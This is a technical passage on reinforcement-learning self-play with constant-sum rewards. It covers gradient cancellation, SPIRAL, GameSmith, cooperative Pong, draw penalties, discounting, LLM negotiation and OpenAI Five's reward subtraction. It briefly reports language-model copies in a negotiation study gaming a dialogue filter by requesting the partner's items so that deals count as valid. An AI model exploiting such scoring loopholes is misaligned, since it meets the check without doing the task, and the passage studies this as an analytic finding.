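The own-seat terms split into a joint part and a competitive part. The competitive part depends on the product (R1 − R2)(S1 − S2). In ordinary self-play, the two seats make separate moves, so S1 and S2 usually differ. When one answer fills both seats, S1 = S2 and the product is zero, however large the difference between the rewards. The joint part is also zero because the rewards sum to zero, so the own-seat terms cancel in every sample.

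Nie and colleagues say the theorem applies only to this implementation, not to self-play with separate copies of the policy or to asymmetric normalization groups. It also leaves out any penalty for drifting from a reference model. Such a penalty can still change theta but carries no information about the game. Collecting a separate sequence of moves from each seat avoids the problem. Li and colleagues do this, as do Liu and colleagues, who also keep a separate baseline for each role.

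### Scoring how far an answer can be exploited

Nie and colleagues instead give each answer a single reward based on its exploitability, the sum of the two players' regrets. Exploitability is zero exactly when neither player can gain by switching strategies, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. To compute the reward, they divide the exploitability by twice the range of payoffs in the table and subtract the result from 1.

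In matching pennies, the row player wins on a match. The payoffs run from −1 to +1, so the range is 2 and the divisor is 4. Suppose an answer has the row player show heads 75% of the time and the column player 50%. The row player can't gain by changing strategy, because the column player shows heads and tails equally often. The column player could gain 0.5 a round by always showing tails, so the exploitability is 0.5 and the reward is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. If both players show heads half the time, the reward is 1, and if both always show heads, it is 0.5.

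This reward can rise even though the game is zero-sum. Each regret is the value of a best reply minus the player's current payoff. When the two regrets are added, the current payoffs cancel because their sum is constant, but the values of the best replies remain. Those values depend on the answer, so changing theta can improve them. This gives the model an objective that covers both roles, which comes from an added calculation of what the players could have done rather than from the payoffs they received.

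Training with exploitability as the reward worked, though not reliably. Nie and colleagues used it to train a language model with 9 billion parameters on tables with two or three moves per player, then tested the model on larger tables. On tables with five moves per player, the untrained model found a nearly unexploitable answer within four attempts in 2% of games. After training, the three runs scored 58%, 40% and 14%, an average of 37%. Training the model to imitate solutions from a conventional solver instead reached 61%.

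### Matching pennies with an unlabelled coin

The own-seat signal can cancel even when the seats move separately. Suppose the network in matching pennies gets no role label, so it plays heads with the same probability, p, in both seats and draws each seat's move independently.

Seat 1's own-seat slope is 2(2p − 1), and seat 2's is −2(2p − 1). At p = 0.75, they are +1 and −1. With a role label, each slope would update a separate probability, but without one, both apply to p and cancel at every value of p. Training therefore does not move p on average, even though only a fair coin is safe from exploitation. If p starts at 1, seat 2 loses every round and the network never learns to play differently.

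In the high-low game, a shared probability does no harm because the two slopes have the same sign. In matching pennies, when the shared probability favors heads, seat 1 gains by showing heads more often and seat 2 gains equally by showing heads less often.

Unlike in role-merged GRPO, individual episodes here can produce nonzero updates. If the coins match, S1 and S2 are equal and the returns are opposite, so the own-seat update is zero. If they differ, the update to theta, the logit of p, is proportional to −1 when seat 1 shows heads and +1 when it shows tails. These two outcomes are equally likely, so theta fluctuates without a preferred direction. If a single flip determined both coins, they would always match and every update would be zero, which is a simple analogue of role-merged scoring.

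### Zero on average and zero in every sample

A gradient that is zero only on average can still move a network, because training follows noisy estimates of it.

Suppose that in the high-low game at p = 1/2, the reward is 1 for a win, 1/2 each for equal picks, and 0 for a loss, so the total is always 1. Without a baseline, one episode's estimate of the summed-return gradient is 1 × (S1 + S2), where S is +1/2 for a pick of high and −1/2 for a pick of low. The table lists this estimate and the own-seat update R1 S1 + R2 S2 for the four equally likely outcomes. A baseline of 1 for the total corresponds to 1/2 for each seat.

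| Picks of seats 1 and 2 | Summed return, no baseline | Summed return, baseline 1 | Own-seat update, no baseline | Own-seat update, baseline 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| High, low | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Low, high | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Low, low | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Without a baseline, the summed-return estimate is −1, 0 or +1, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/2, so a network that followed it would drift at random. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the variance held at 1/2, theta would typically move about 1 from its starting point in 200 episodes, enough to take p from 50% to 73% or 27%. Someone who saw only the final network might mistake this drift for learning. Averaging many episodes before each update reduces the noise, and subtracting a baseline of 1 removes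 it completely.

The own-seat columns show how the same noise affects ordinary self-play. The average push towards high is +0.25 with or without the baseline, but the baseline cuts the variance to a third. All of the noise it removes comes from the joint part, which contributes only noise in a constant-sum game. The size of this noise depends on the total, c. If c were 100 instead of 1 and the difference between winning and losing stayed the same, the variance of the summed-return estimate without a baseline would be 5,000. Li and colleagues point out that the best baseline is close to the expected return for a given game and seat, and that most games favour the player who moves first.

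Aghajohari and colleagues' corollary also holds only on average. Their step uses only R1, so it can be nonzero in a single episode even when the returns always sum to zero. In the high-low game with rewards of +1 and −1, at p = 0.75, the step is −0.5 when seat 1 picks high and seat 2 picks low, and +0.5 when the picks are reversed.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on several answers at once. With such rewards, the group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the moves it is used to evaluate. Suppose two answers form a group and both receive a bonus for being different from each other. The bonus raises both rewards and the group mean by the same amount, so it cancels out of both advantages in every sample. This game is not constant-sum, because more varied answers would raise the total reward. Subtracting the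 mean therefore removes a real joint objective and leaves only the competition between the two answers.

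## SPIRAL: a language model trained on zero-sum games against itself

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built SPIRAL to test whether a language model that plays simple games against itself also gets better at other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics. SPIRAL's design closely fits the four assumptions, and the model still improved a great deal.

### Three games with mirrored rewards

The model trains on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card, the third stays out of play, and the players check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and each resource is worth a different amount to each player.

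On each turn, the model reads the game state and its role label, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a move. It receives no reward until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The published algorithm computes one player's return from the final position and sets the other's to its negative, so the returns sum to zero whatever the game's rules.

This matters for invalid moves, which were probably common at first. The untrained model's Tic-Tac-Toe games lasted 1.69 moves on average, but completing a line takes at least five. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they score an invalid move. If the offender lost 1 point and the opponent received 0, the total would be −1, and learning the rules would be a joint objective for the two copies. If the code follows the published algorithm, the opponent receives +1 instead and the total stays at 0.

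Simple Negotiation is not naturally a constant-sum game. Suppose seat 1 gives seat 2 a unit of wood for a sheep. The wood is worth 4 to seat 1 and 10 to seat 2, while the sheep is worth 9 to seat 1 and 7 to seat 2. Both gain from the trade, seat 1 by 5 and seat 2 by 3.

The scoring removes this common interest. In the negotiation template that Li and colleagues built from this game, the player whose inventory grew more in value wins, and equal growth is a draw. According to *Breaking the Impasse*, the player with the more valuable inventory wins the negotiation game in TextArena, the collection from which SPIRAL takes its games. Under the growth rule, the trade above earns seat 1 a return of +1 and seat 2 a return of −1, so the returns don't reflect the 8 points of joint gain. If this were the only possible trade, seat 2 would do better to refuse it and take the draw. Players can still agree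 on trades because they don't know each other's values.

### What the update credits

Liu and colleagues give the basic update in their Equation 1. In the notation used here, it is

gradient of J = E[R1 S1 + R2 S2]

averaged over the three games. The right-hand side is the own-seat terms, with S1 and S2 covering everything the model wrote in each seat, including its reasoning. The two seats write separate replies, so the update does not cancel as it does in role-merged GRPO.

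The left-hand side is harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues never define J separately. J can't be the summed return, whose gradient is zero. The notation makes sense if J is the expected return against a frozen copy of the current network, added up over the two seats, but then J becomes a slightly different function after every update.

The training settings match the assumptions well:

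- Exact constancy: the returns are mirrored, and the discount factor is 1.0, so the timing of a reward makes no difference.
- Two players: every game has two seats, and the same parameters fill both.
- A fixed reward function: the rules of the game decide who won, without a judge model.
- No outside terms: the coefficients for the KL penalty, which would discourage the model from drifting away from its starting point, are both 0.

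The program also clips large updates and uses each batch of games twice, so its steps only approximate Equation 1, but this doesn't change the summed return.

### Role-conditioned advantage estimation

The seats in these games are not equally good. Moving first is an advantage in Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, so a win from the first seat is less impressive than a win from the second. Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) accounts for this by keeping a separate baseline for each game and each seat. After an episode, the program updates the seat's baseline b and then calculates the advantage A:

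new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R

A = R − new b

Both baselines start at 0. If seat 1 wins the first game, the baselines become +0.05 and −0.05, and the advantages are +0.95 and −0.95. If the second game is a draw, the baselines shrink to +0.0475 and −0.0475, and the advantages are −0.0475 and +0.0475. The draw counts slightly against seat 1 because it has the better record.

The two baselines always sum to zero, because each new sum is 0.95 times the old sum plus 0.05 times the sum of the returns, and both of those are zero. The advantages therefore also sum to zero, and the update from one episode is A1 (S1 − S2), where A1 is seat 1's advantage. The joint part of the update is zero in every episode, not just on average.

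One detail looks like a mistake. A baseline must not depend on the moves it helps to evaluate, but here the program includes the current return in the baseline before subtracting it. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that this is harmless:

A = 0.95 × (R − old b)

The old baseline comes from earlier games, so it doesn't bias the update. The only effect is to make the average update 5% smaller, as a slightly lower learning rate would.

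RAE matters most when one seat nearly always wins. Suppose seat 1 wins every game, however either side plays. Without a baseline, training makes every reply from seat 1 more probable and every reply from seat 2 less probable, regardless of quality. With RAE, the baselines for the two seats approach +1 and −1, so the updates shrink toward zero.

### Better players with the same total

Self-play in the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks. Six of these test mathematics and two test broader knowledge and reasoning. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds and again got an average of 44.5, give or take 0.5. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7. Self-play raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base by 10.1 points, but that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct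 by only 2.0.

The model also got better at the games. Its average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a fixed opponent, rose from 18% to 47%. Against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier, it won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Margins this small could be noise, but they could also add up to a large improvement. If the model won 51.7% of games against its predecessor after each of the run's 25 intervals, and these gains accumulated as in the Elo system, the final model would beat the initial one in about 85% of games.

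Meanwhile, in games between two current copies of the model, the first player's win rate rose from 42.7% before training to 62.4% at the end, so the second player's fell from 57.3% to 37.6%.

A comparison on Kuhn Poker shows that a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve when its objective can rise. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its expected return could increase because it occupied only one seat. Its win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark average ended at 33.4, slightly below where it started. Self-play on the same game, where the summed return is constant, reached an average of 43.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the fixed-opponent result to the model learning to exploit that opponent's habits.

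### When both copies get worse

Without RAE, the model's replies shrank during training from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it gave answers such as "bet" with no reasoning. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse, but they are inconsistent about when it happened. They place it within 100 steps in one passage and after 200 in another, and they put the fall in mathematics at around step 150.

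SPIRAL attributes the collapse to noisy gradients, which RAE reduces. The size of the updates did fluctuate erratically before dropping to near zero, but it is less clear that RAE removes enough noise to explain the difference. When a player wins 62.4% of games without draws, its average return is about 0.25, and subtracting that average lowers the average squared return by only 6%. At the initial win rates, the reduction is 2%. However, these figures average over the games and come from training with RAE. Individual games may be more lopsided, and a run without RAE may become more lopsided as it goes on.

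The constant sum may also explain why nothing stopped the decline, though this is an inference, not a finding from the experiment. If both copies stop reasoning, both play worse, but their returns still sum to zero. Similarly, two perfect Tic-Tac-Toe players who draw receive the same reward as two negotiators who never manage a trade. Since a decline that both copies share doesn't change the summed return, a developer needs another measure to detect it, such as the length of the replies or the results against a fixed opponent.

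If reasoning helps a player win, self-play still favours it, because the own-seat terms make reasoning more probable, just as they raise p in the high-low game. But the model has to reason in some of its games first. In the high-low game, the average push on theta is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.01. A joint reward for good play would also have a weak gradient once the model had almost stopped reasoning, but it would have opposed the decline in reasoning earlier, while reasoned replies were still common.

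The constant sum also cannot be the whole cause, because the runs with RAE did not collapse even though RAE leaves the summed return at zero and adds no joint reward. The two explanations are compatible, since noise may have started the decline and the games provided no joint reward to counter it.

A model can get worse even with separate baselines for each seat. In the negotiation experiments in *Breaking the Impasse*, self-play made games longer and raised the training reward while the model's win rate against Gemini-2.0 fell. Both seats' rewards can't rise in a zero-sum game, so the reported reward probably covers only one seat or includes something else, such as the bonus for correctly formatted replies. The outcomes became almost completely predictable, so the baselines matched the returns, the advantages approached zero, and learning stopped.

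The proposed remedy, DEPT, raises the baseline for the most common outcome and lowers it for rare ones. According to the published formulas, it does this for both seats, so a rare outcome raises both advantages. In effect, DEPT gives the two copies a shared incentive, absent from the game itself, to produce varied results. In negotiation, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won an average of 32% of games against three fixed opponents, compared with 17% for the same model trained with SPIRAL's method.

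### GameSmith: more games and a different baseline

GameSmith, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, extends SPIRAL to many more games. A language model writes new games based on SPIRAL's three, and the new and original games have 336 variants in total. The generated code decides which moves are legal and who has won, but fixed code assigns the rewards. Automatic tests confirm that the rewards sum to zero, even when a player attempts illegal moves. Li and colleagues deliberately introduced six errors that broke this property, and the tests caught all of them.

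RAE works poorly with so many games because the model plays each one only a few times. With SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at 0 moves only 23% of the way to the true average after five plays. GameSmith replaces RAE with CRAB, which combines two estimates of the expected return. One is the average return from the other plays of the same game and seat in the current batch. The other is a prediction from earlier batches, based on the game's rules, its size and the seat. In the main experiments, the model plays each sampled game five times per step, and CRAB weights the two estimates equally.

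For example, suppose a seat's other four games had an average return of 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1. The baseline is then 0.3, so a win has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss has an advantage of −1.3. CRAB also subtracts half of the estimated value of the player's position before the move, so a winning move from a strong position gets less credit than one from a weak position.

The constant sum limits how useful the prediction can be. The prediction adds separate contributions from the rules, the size and the seat, with no interaction between them. The rules and size are the same for both seats, whose returns always average to zero. If the fit includes both seats of every episode, the best weights for the rules and size therefore contribute nothing. The prediction then reduces to a general first-mover advantage and can't represent a game that favours the second player.

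CRAB's baseline leaves the average update unchanged, even when the baseline is poor. Li and colleagues prove this for the combined estimate, and the same argument covers the value of the position, which the program calculates before the move. Unlike in RAE, the two seats' advantages need not cancel in every episode, because the value of the position changes from move to move. The leftover amounts are noise that averages to zero, so CRAB doesn't create a joint objective.

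The results on 13 benchmarks favour CRAB, though most of the improvement came before self-play. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's games raised its average from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play with CRAB then raised it to 64.9, while RAE on the same games reached 62.7. CRAB also beat RAE on the three other models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Its gain over imitation alone ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points across all four models. The scores come from selected checkpoints of each self-play run, so the selection may explain part of the smallest gains.

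The comparison supports the idea that noise can damage a model. RAE and CRAB have the same average update apart from scale, but with RAE the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell below its starting point by step 40 and recovered only near the end. Its score on the knowledge benchmarks had dropped by more than five points by step 120. The games don't test that knowledge, so losing it didn't directly lower either copy's reward.

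GameSmith's length penalty gives the two copies a joint objective. A copy loses 1.5 points for a reply of more than 15,360 tokens, and Li and colleagues describe no matching gain for its opponent. If each copy writes one such reply, their returns sum to −3 instead of 0. Both can avoid this loss by writing shorter replies, so the gradient of the summed return is no longer zero in general.

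## Pong with an adjustable reward: what exact constancy requires

GameSmith's length penalty breaks the constant sum only in episodes with an overlong reply. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) studied departures of every size from a constant sum, up to full cooperation. They used Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

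### The experiment

A player who lets the ball past receives −1, and the player who scores receives ρ, which Tampuu and colleagues set to nine values between +1 and −1. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At ρ = −1, both players receive −1 whenever either misses. In between, scoring is still better than conceding, but each point reduces the players' combined reward by 1 − ρ.

Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, which learned from that paddle's rewards alone. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each available action instead of following a policy gradient. The experiment therefore shows how the players' incentives change with the reward, but it doesn't measure the gradient of a shared network.

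At each value of ρ, the two networks trained for 12.5 million time steps and then played ten games to 21 points. The table gives the averages.

| ρ | Pair's reward per point | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
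| 0 | −1 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | −1.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −1.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | −2 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

In the last two rows, the rallies are more than 50 times as long as in ordinary Pong. The networks sometimes moved both paddles to the top edge and hit the ball straight across. A paddle at the edge can move in only one direction, so the occasional random action does less harm there, and the ball could stay in play almost indefinitely. Not every rally settled into this pattern, and the spread in rally length between games is about as large as the averages.

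As ρ falls, rally length first drops from about 7 hits to 4.3 at ρ = 0, then rises. One possible reason for the drop is that the scorer receives nothing at ρ = 0, so the total size of the rewards is half what it is at either end of the scale, and the networks have less to learn from. In the journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), the rewards have the same total size at every setting.

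Serving changes much earlier than rallying. After each point, the scorer must press "fire" to serve. The test games had four possible actions and 1% random actions, so a network that never selected "fire" would still serve by chance about once in 400 frames. For every ρ of 0 or less, serving times are near or above 400 frames, which means that the networks were no longer serving deliberately. This was true at ρ = 0 even though rallies there were the shortest of all.

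Tampuu and colleagues explain the difference in the journal version, where serving followed the same pattern. Between equal players, each point gives each player an average reward of (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative for every ρ below 1, so a player generally does better not to serve. But once the ball is in play, scoring still gives a higher reward than conceding unless ρ is −1. A player can also hold up a serve alone, whereas an endless rally takes two skilled players.

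The networks still served fairly quickly at ρ = 0.5, where each lost an average of 0.25 per point. A server may sometimes have caught its opponent out of position. The networks also overestimated their future rewards. In ordinary Pong, both usually predicted about +0.5, though the expected reward for two equal players is about 0. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that better estimates might have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ.

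### Constant per point, but not per episode

At ρ = 0.5, the two players' rewards sum to −0.5 on every point. The game is still not constant-sum, because that requires a constant total over a whole episode, and the players influence how many points they play. A game to 21 lasts between 21 and 41 points, so the total ranges from −10.5 to −20.5. Over a fixed time, the pair also loses less reward by rallying longer and serving later.

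If the rules fixed the number of points at 30, the total would be −15 however the two sides played, and the game would be constant-sum again. At ρ = 1 no such rule is needed, because the two sides' rewards for each point sum to zero, so the total is zero for any number of points.

A rule against stalling can also break the constant sum. In the current two-player version of the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a player who doesn't serve within two seconds loses a point's worth of reward, and the opponent gains nothing. According to the documentation, the game is therefore no longer purely zero-sum. If two copies of a network played each other, their combined reward would be higher when both served on time.

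### Draws that cost both sides

A football match yields 3 points in total if one team wins and 2 if it is drawn. If one network played both teams, J would therefore be 3 minus the probability of a draw, and following its gradient would make draws less likely. Haugen and Heen (2018), in *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives*, show that two teams have nothing to gain from a deal if a win is worth exactly twice as much as a draw. This is the constant-sum condition, which English football met until 1981.

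Under the present rules, two teams can gain by taking turns to win, and they gain most if both matches would otherwise have been drawn. In Haugen and Heen's model, two equal teams win, draw and lose with probability 1/3 each, so each averages 2.67 points over two matches, compared with 3 if they trade wins.

A higher total can still leave one side worse off. Suppose one team wins half of its matches against the other, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. Playing normally, it expects 3.5 points from the two matches and its opponent expects 2. Trading wins would raise the pair's total from 5.5 to 6, but the stronger team would lose half a point, so it should refuse.

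Incentives also don't always change behaviour. Haugen and Heen report that 27% of matches in the English top division ended in draws both from 1946 to 1981 and afterwards. They found no proof of collusion in recent European seasons, although they consider their data consistent with it.

Penalties for draws appear in self-play research too. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated robots to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. In their sumo game, the winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000, but after a draw both receive −1000. The pair's total is therefore 0 or −2000. Two copies that always drew could gain 1000 each on average by taking turns to win. (In training, the opponent was a randomly chosen older version of the robot, so the newest parameters did not usually fill both seats.)

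The high-low game shows what such a penalty does to ordinary self-play. Suppose equal picks cost each seat d instead of paying 0. The own-seat terms, measured as a slope in p, are then

2 + d(2 − 4p)

where the 2 is the competitive part and the rest is the joint part. Above p = 1/2, more picks of high mean more draws, so the joint part is negative. With d = 1, where a draw is as bad as a loss, as in sumo, the sum is 4 − 4p. The push towards high weakens but never reverses, and the copies end up drawing every game. With d = 1.5 the sum is 5 − 6p, and training settles at p = 5/6. The copies then still draw 72% of their games, compared with 50% at p = 1/2, where the summed return is highest.

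### A shared reward that fades out

Robots that cannot yet stand seldom win a wrestling match, so the result alone gives them little to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began training with an additional reward at every step. The formula for the reward at step t is

α × (exploration reward) + (1 − α) × (result, paid at the last step)

where α falls steadily to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in the penalty-kick game. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a post about the same work, the sumo version adapts a reward for learning to walk. It drops the term for speed and adds a penalty for distance from the centre of the ring.

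A humanoid wrestler receives 5 points per step for staying upright and loses 5 if it is down, with deductions for effort and impact. Both wrestlers can collect the 5 points, so early in training they have a joint objective of staying on their feet and keeping the match going. With Bansal and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, standing forever is worth up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1000 before deductions, the same as an immediate win.

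Bansal and colleagues trained some robots without fading out the exploration reward. The wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and lost by a clear margin to robots trained with the fading reward. Once α reaches 0, the two robots no longer have a common interest in standing. They keep the skill because a wrestler that falls over loses. The sum of the rewards is still not constant, because the draw penalty remains.

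### Discounting

Many training programs multiply a reward that arrives after T steps by γ^T, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If a game gives rewards only at the end, the two copies' discounted total is c × γ^T instead of c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that total is 0.605 after 50 steps and 0.366 after 100, so shorter games increase the copies' combined reward.

With discounting, chess scored as 1, 1/2 and 0 is therefore no longer equivalent to chess scored as +1, 0 and −1. The winner prefers an early end on either scale. With +1, 0 and −1, the loser gains as much from delay as the winner loses, because a loss of 1 shrinks with time, so the two effects cancel. With 1, 1/2 and 0, the loser receives 0 whenever the game ends, so only the winner cares when it ends. If a win scored 0 and a loss −1, only the loser would care, and would prefer delay.

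Zero-sum and constant-sum rewards are thus interchangeable only without discounting or in games of fixed length. Even with zero-sum rewards, the two players' returns can fail to sum to zero if each player's discounting counts only its own moves. For example, a player who wins on its third move, after two by its opponent, might receive 0.99³ while the opponent receives −0.99², for a sum of about −0.01.

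### How much a small breach can do

Suppose R1 + R2 always stays within ε of c. The total can be written as c + D, where D lies between −ε and ε. The constant c contributes nothing to the summed-return gradient, which leaves

gradient of J = E[D (S1 + S2)]

and the size of this is at most ε × E|S1 + S2|. A small breach can therefore produce only a small gradient, and no amount of training can raise J by more than 2ε.

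The gradient can reach the bound. In the high-low game at p = 1/2, S1 + S2 is +1 if both seats pick high, −1 if both pick low, and 0 otherwise, so E|S1 + S2| is 1/2. If the pair receives a total of +ε when both pick high and −ε when both pick low, the gradient in theta is exactly ε/2. In longer games, S1 + S2 sums over more moves and tends to be larger in magnitude, so the same ε permits a larger gradient.

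A small gradient can still determine a behaviour if no other gradient affects it. Suppose seat 1 also chooses between a short and a long version of the high-low game, using a separate parameter. The choice doesn't affect who wins, but the long version lowers each seat's return by 0.01. The competitive part is zero for this parameter because the average difference between the returns is the same in both versions. The joint part gives a slope of −0.01, compared with the slope of +2 that makes the network pick high.

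The push towards short games is 200 times weaker, but nothing opposes it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update would reduce the share of long games from 50% to 10% in about 13,000 episodes. By then the network picks high almost every time, nearly every game is a draw, and the penalty for long games is almost the only reward left. Like game length, politeness and writing style can be subject to a weak but unopposed push if they don't affect who wins.

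Serving in Pong comes close, because delaying the next point between equal players hardly changes who is ahead but changes how many points they play. This fits the finding that serving times rose at values of ρ where rallies had not yet become longer.

### One negotiation game under three objectives

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied the reward similarly for a language model. In their game, two players divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each item is worth a different amount to each player. They discuss the division and then privately submit the items they want. If the two requests don't add up exactly to the available set, both score 0.

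If X and Y are the values of the two players' items, player 1 receives X + λY and player 2 receives Y + λX, for a total of (1 + λ)(X + Y). At λ = 1, both players receive the joint value X + Y. At λ = 0, each receives only its own value. At λ = −1, each receives its own value minus the other's, so the total is always zero.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each of ten rounds. After each round, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. Average scores rose from 0.7 to 12.1 at λ = 1 and from 0.4 to 5.8 at λ = 0. Scores with human partners also rose, from 4.6 to 11.6 at λ = 1 and from 0.8 to 4.9 at λ = 0.

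Most of the improvement came from reaching agreements at all. The untrained model reached one in 6.8% of its games against itself, and the trained models did so in more than 90%. Both objectives give the copies a common interest in agreeing, because neither gets any reward without a deal. Dialogues became longer at λ = 1 and shorter at λ = 0. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because cooperating copies gain by sharing all their information, while long arguments between competitors tend to end without a deal.

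At λ = −1 the average score in self-play is always 0, so Liao and colleagues tested the model against GPT-4 instead. The model did not improve, and in preliminary games with humans it failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time.

The training in this condition was not purely zero-sum, though. Profitable games were rare, so Liao and colleagues also kept dialogues that ended in an agreement with a score of 0. Fine-tuning on selected dialogues works roughly like REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for each kept dialogue and 0 for each discarded one:

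| Outcome at λ = −1 | Rewards in the game | Dialogues kept |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Agreement that favours one player | one positive, one negative | 1 |
| Agreement with equal scores | 0, 0 | 2 |

The game's rewards sum to zero in every row, but the number of kept dialogues varies. The selection gave the two copies a joint objective of agreeing, preferably on equal scores.

The copies did learn to agree with each other, but partly by submitting the items that their opponent should receive instead of their own. When both players do this, their requests still add up to the full set, so the deal counts as valid. The deal fails when the partner follows the instructions. Liao and colleagues attribute this behavior to the small number of successful games, which let a few odd ones dominate the training data.

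Their result is therefore weak evidence against zero-sum training of language models. SPIRAL later improved newer models by training them on zero-sum games, including a negotiation game, with an update that learns from losses as well as wins. Research on mixed objectives has progressed more slowly. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still describe language-model agents as largely untested where short-term cooperation serves long-term competition. In their conquest game with private negotiations, they raised agents' win rates from 22.2% to 32.7% by changing the prompts, without training the models.

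*Search Self-play* (2025) trains one model to write questions and to answer them. The two roles compete, but they share the objective that the questions be correct. Optimizing the competitive and cooperative objectives together proved inefficient, so the final method keeps the competitive reward and handles the cooperative objective with rejection sampling, which discards unsuitable samples. This filtering can break a constant sum. If the two roles' rewards sum to c in each kept episode and to 0 in each discarded one, the total is constant only when c is 0.

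## More than two seats: OpenAI Five and three-player alliances

Self-play for language models still mostly uses games with two seats. *Stratagem* (2026), for example, defines its competitive games for two players whose rewards sum to zero. Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, has ten seats. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play it, with copies of one network in all ten.

### Ten copies of one network

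Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base. The map also contains creeps, weak units that no player controls. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps, which players call farming.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each hero with a separate copy of a network of about 159 million parameters. The copies had identical parameters, and an extra input identified the hero each one controlled, much like a role label. After ten months of training, the system beat the world champions in April 2019.

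In 80% of the training games, the latest parameters, theta, filled all ten seats. In the other 20%, theta filled only five seats and played against an older version of the network. Theta's total reward wasn't constant in those games, because it could gain at the older version's expense.

A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero, so the final result is weak evidence of whether any one decision was good. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events that usually help a team win. Each hero on the winning team received 5 points. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold it earned. When a team destroyed one of the enemy's outer towers, each of its five heroes received 2.25 points.

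These extra rewards weren't strictly necessary. In a smaller experiment without them, the network still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed much more training. The rewards also gave the teams a common interest, because both could farm creeps at the same time.

### Subtracting the enemy's average

OpenAI (2018) reports that it subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". In such situations, the two sides' rewards add up to more than zero, so both can profit.

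The ten rewards then always sum to zero. Let A be the total that one team earns before the subtraction, and B the other team's total. Each hero on the first team loses B/5, so the five heroes together lose B and end up with A − B. By the same calculation, the second team ends up with B − A, which cancels the first team's total.

Suppose both teams farm peacefully and every hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6 points. The table compares this case with two others, counting only the reward for gold.

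| | Before: each hero in team A, team B | Before: all ten heroes | After: each hero in team A, team B | After: all ten heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody farms | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every hero collects 100 gold | 0.6, 0.6 | 6 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Team A's heroes collect 150 each, team B's 100 | 0.9, 0.6 | 7.5 | +0.3, −0.3 | 0 |

The ten heroes now get no more total reward from farming peacefully than from standing still. Each hero still has a reason to farm, because the gold it earns raises its own reward by the full amount.

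The proof needs teams of equal size. If a team of five earned 5 points and a team of four earned nothing, the subtraction would leave totals of +5 and −4.

The subtraction changes a hero's average update only where the hero's moves affect the enemy's rewards, for example by driving an enemy away from the creeps. Elsewhere, the subtracted amount is just a baseline, and the average push to farm stays the same. So the subtraction makes a truce less attractive by giving each hero a reason to stop the enemy from farming, but it doesn't discourage farming itself.

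Berner and colleagues published comparisons for several training choices but not for the subtraction, so we don't know how peacefully the two teams would have played without it.

### Each team still has a joint objective

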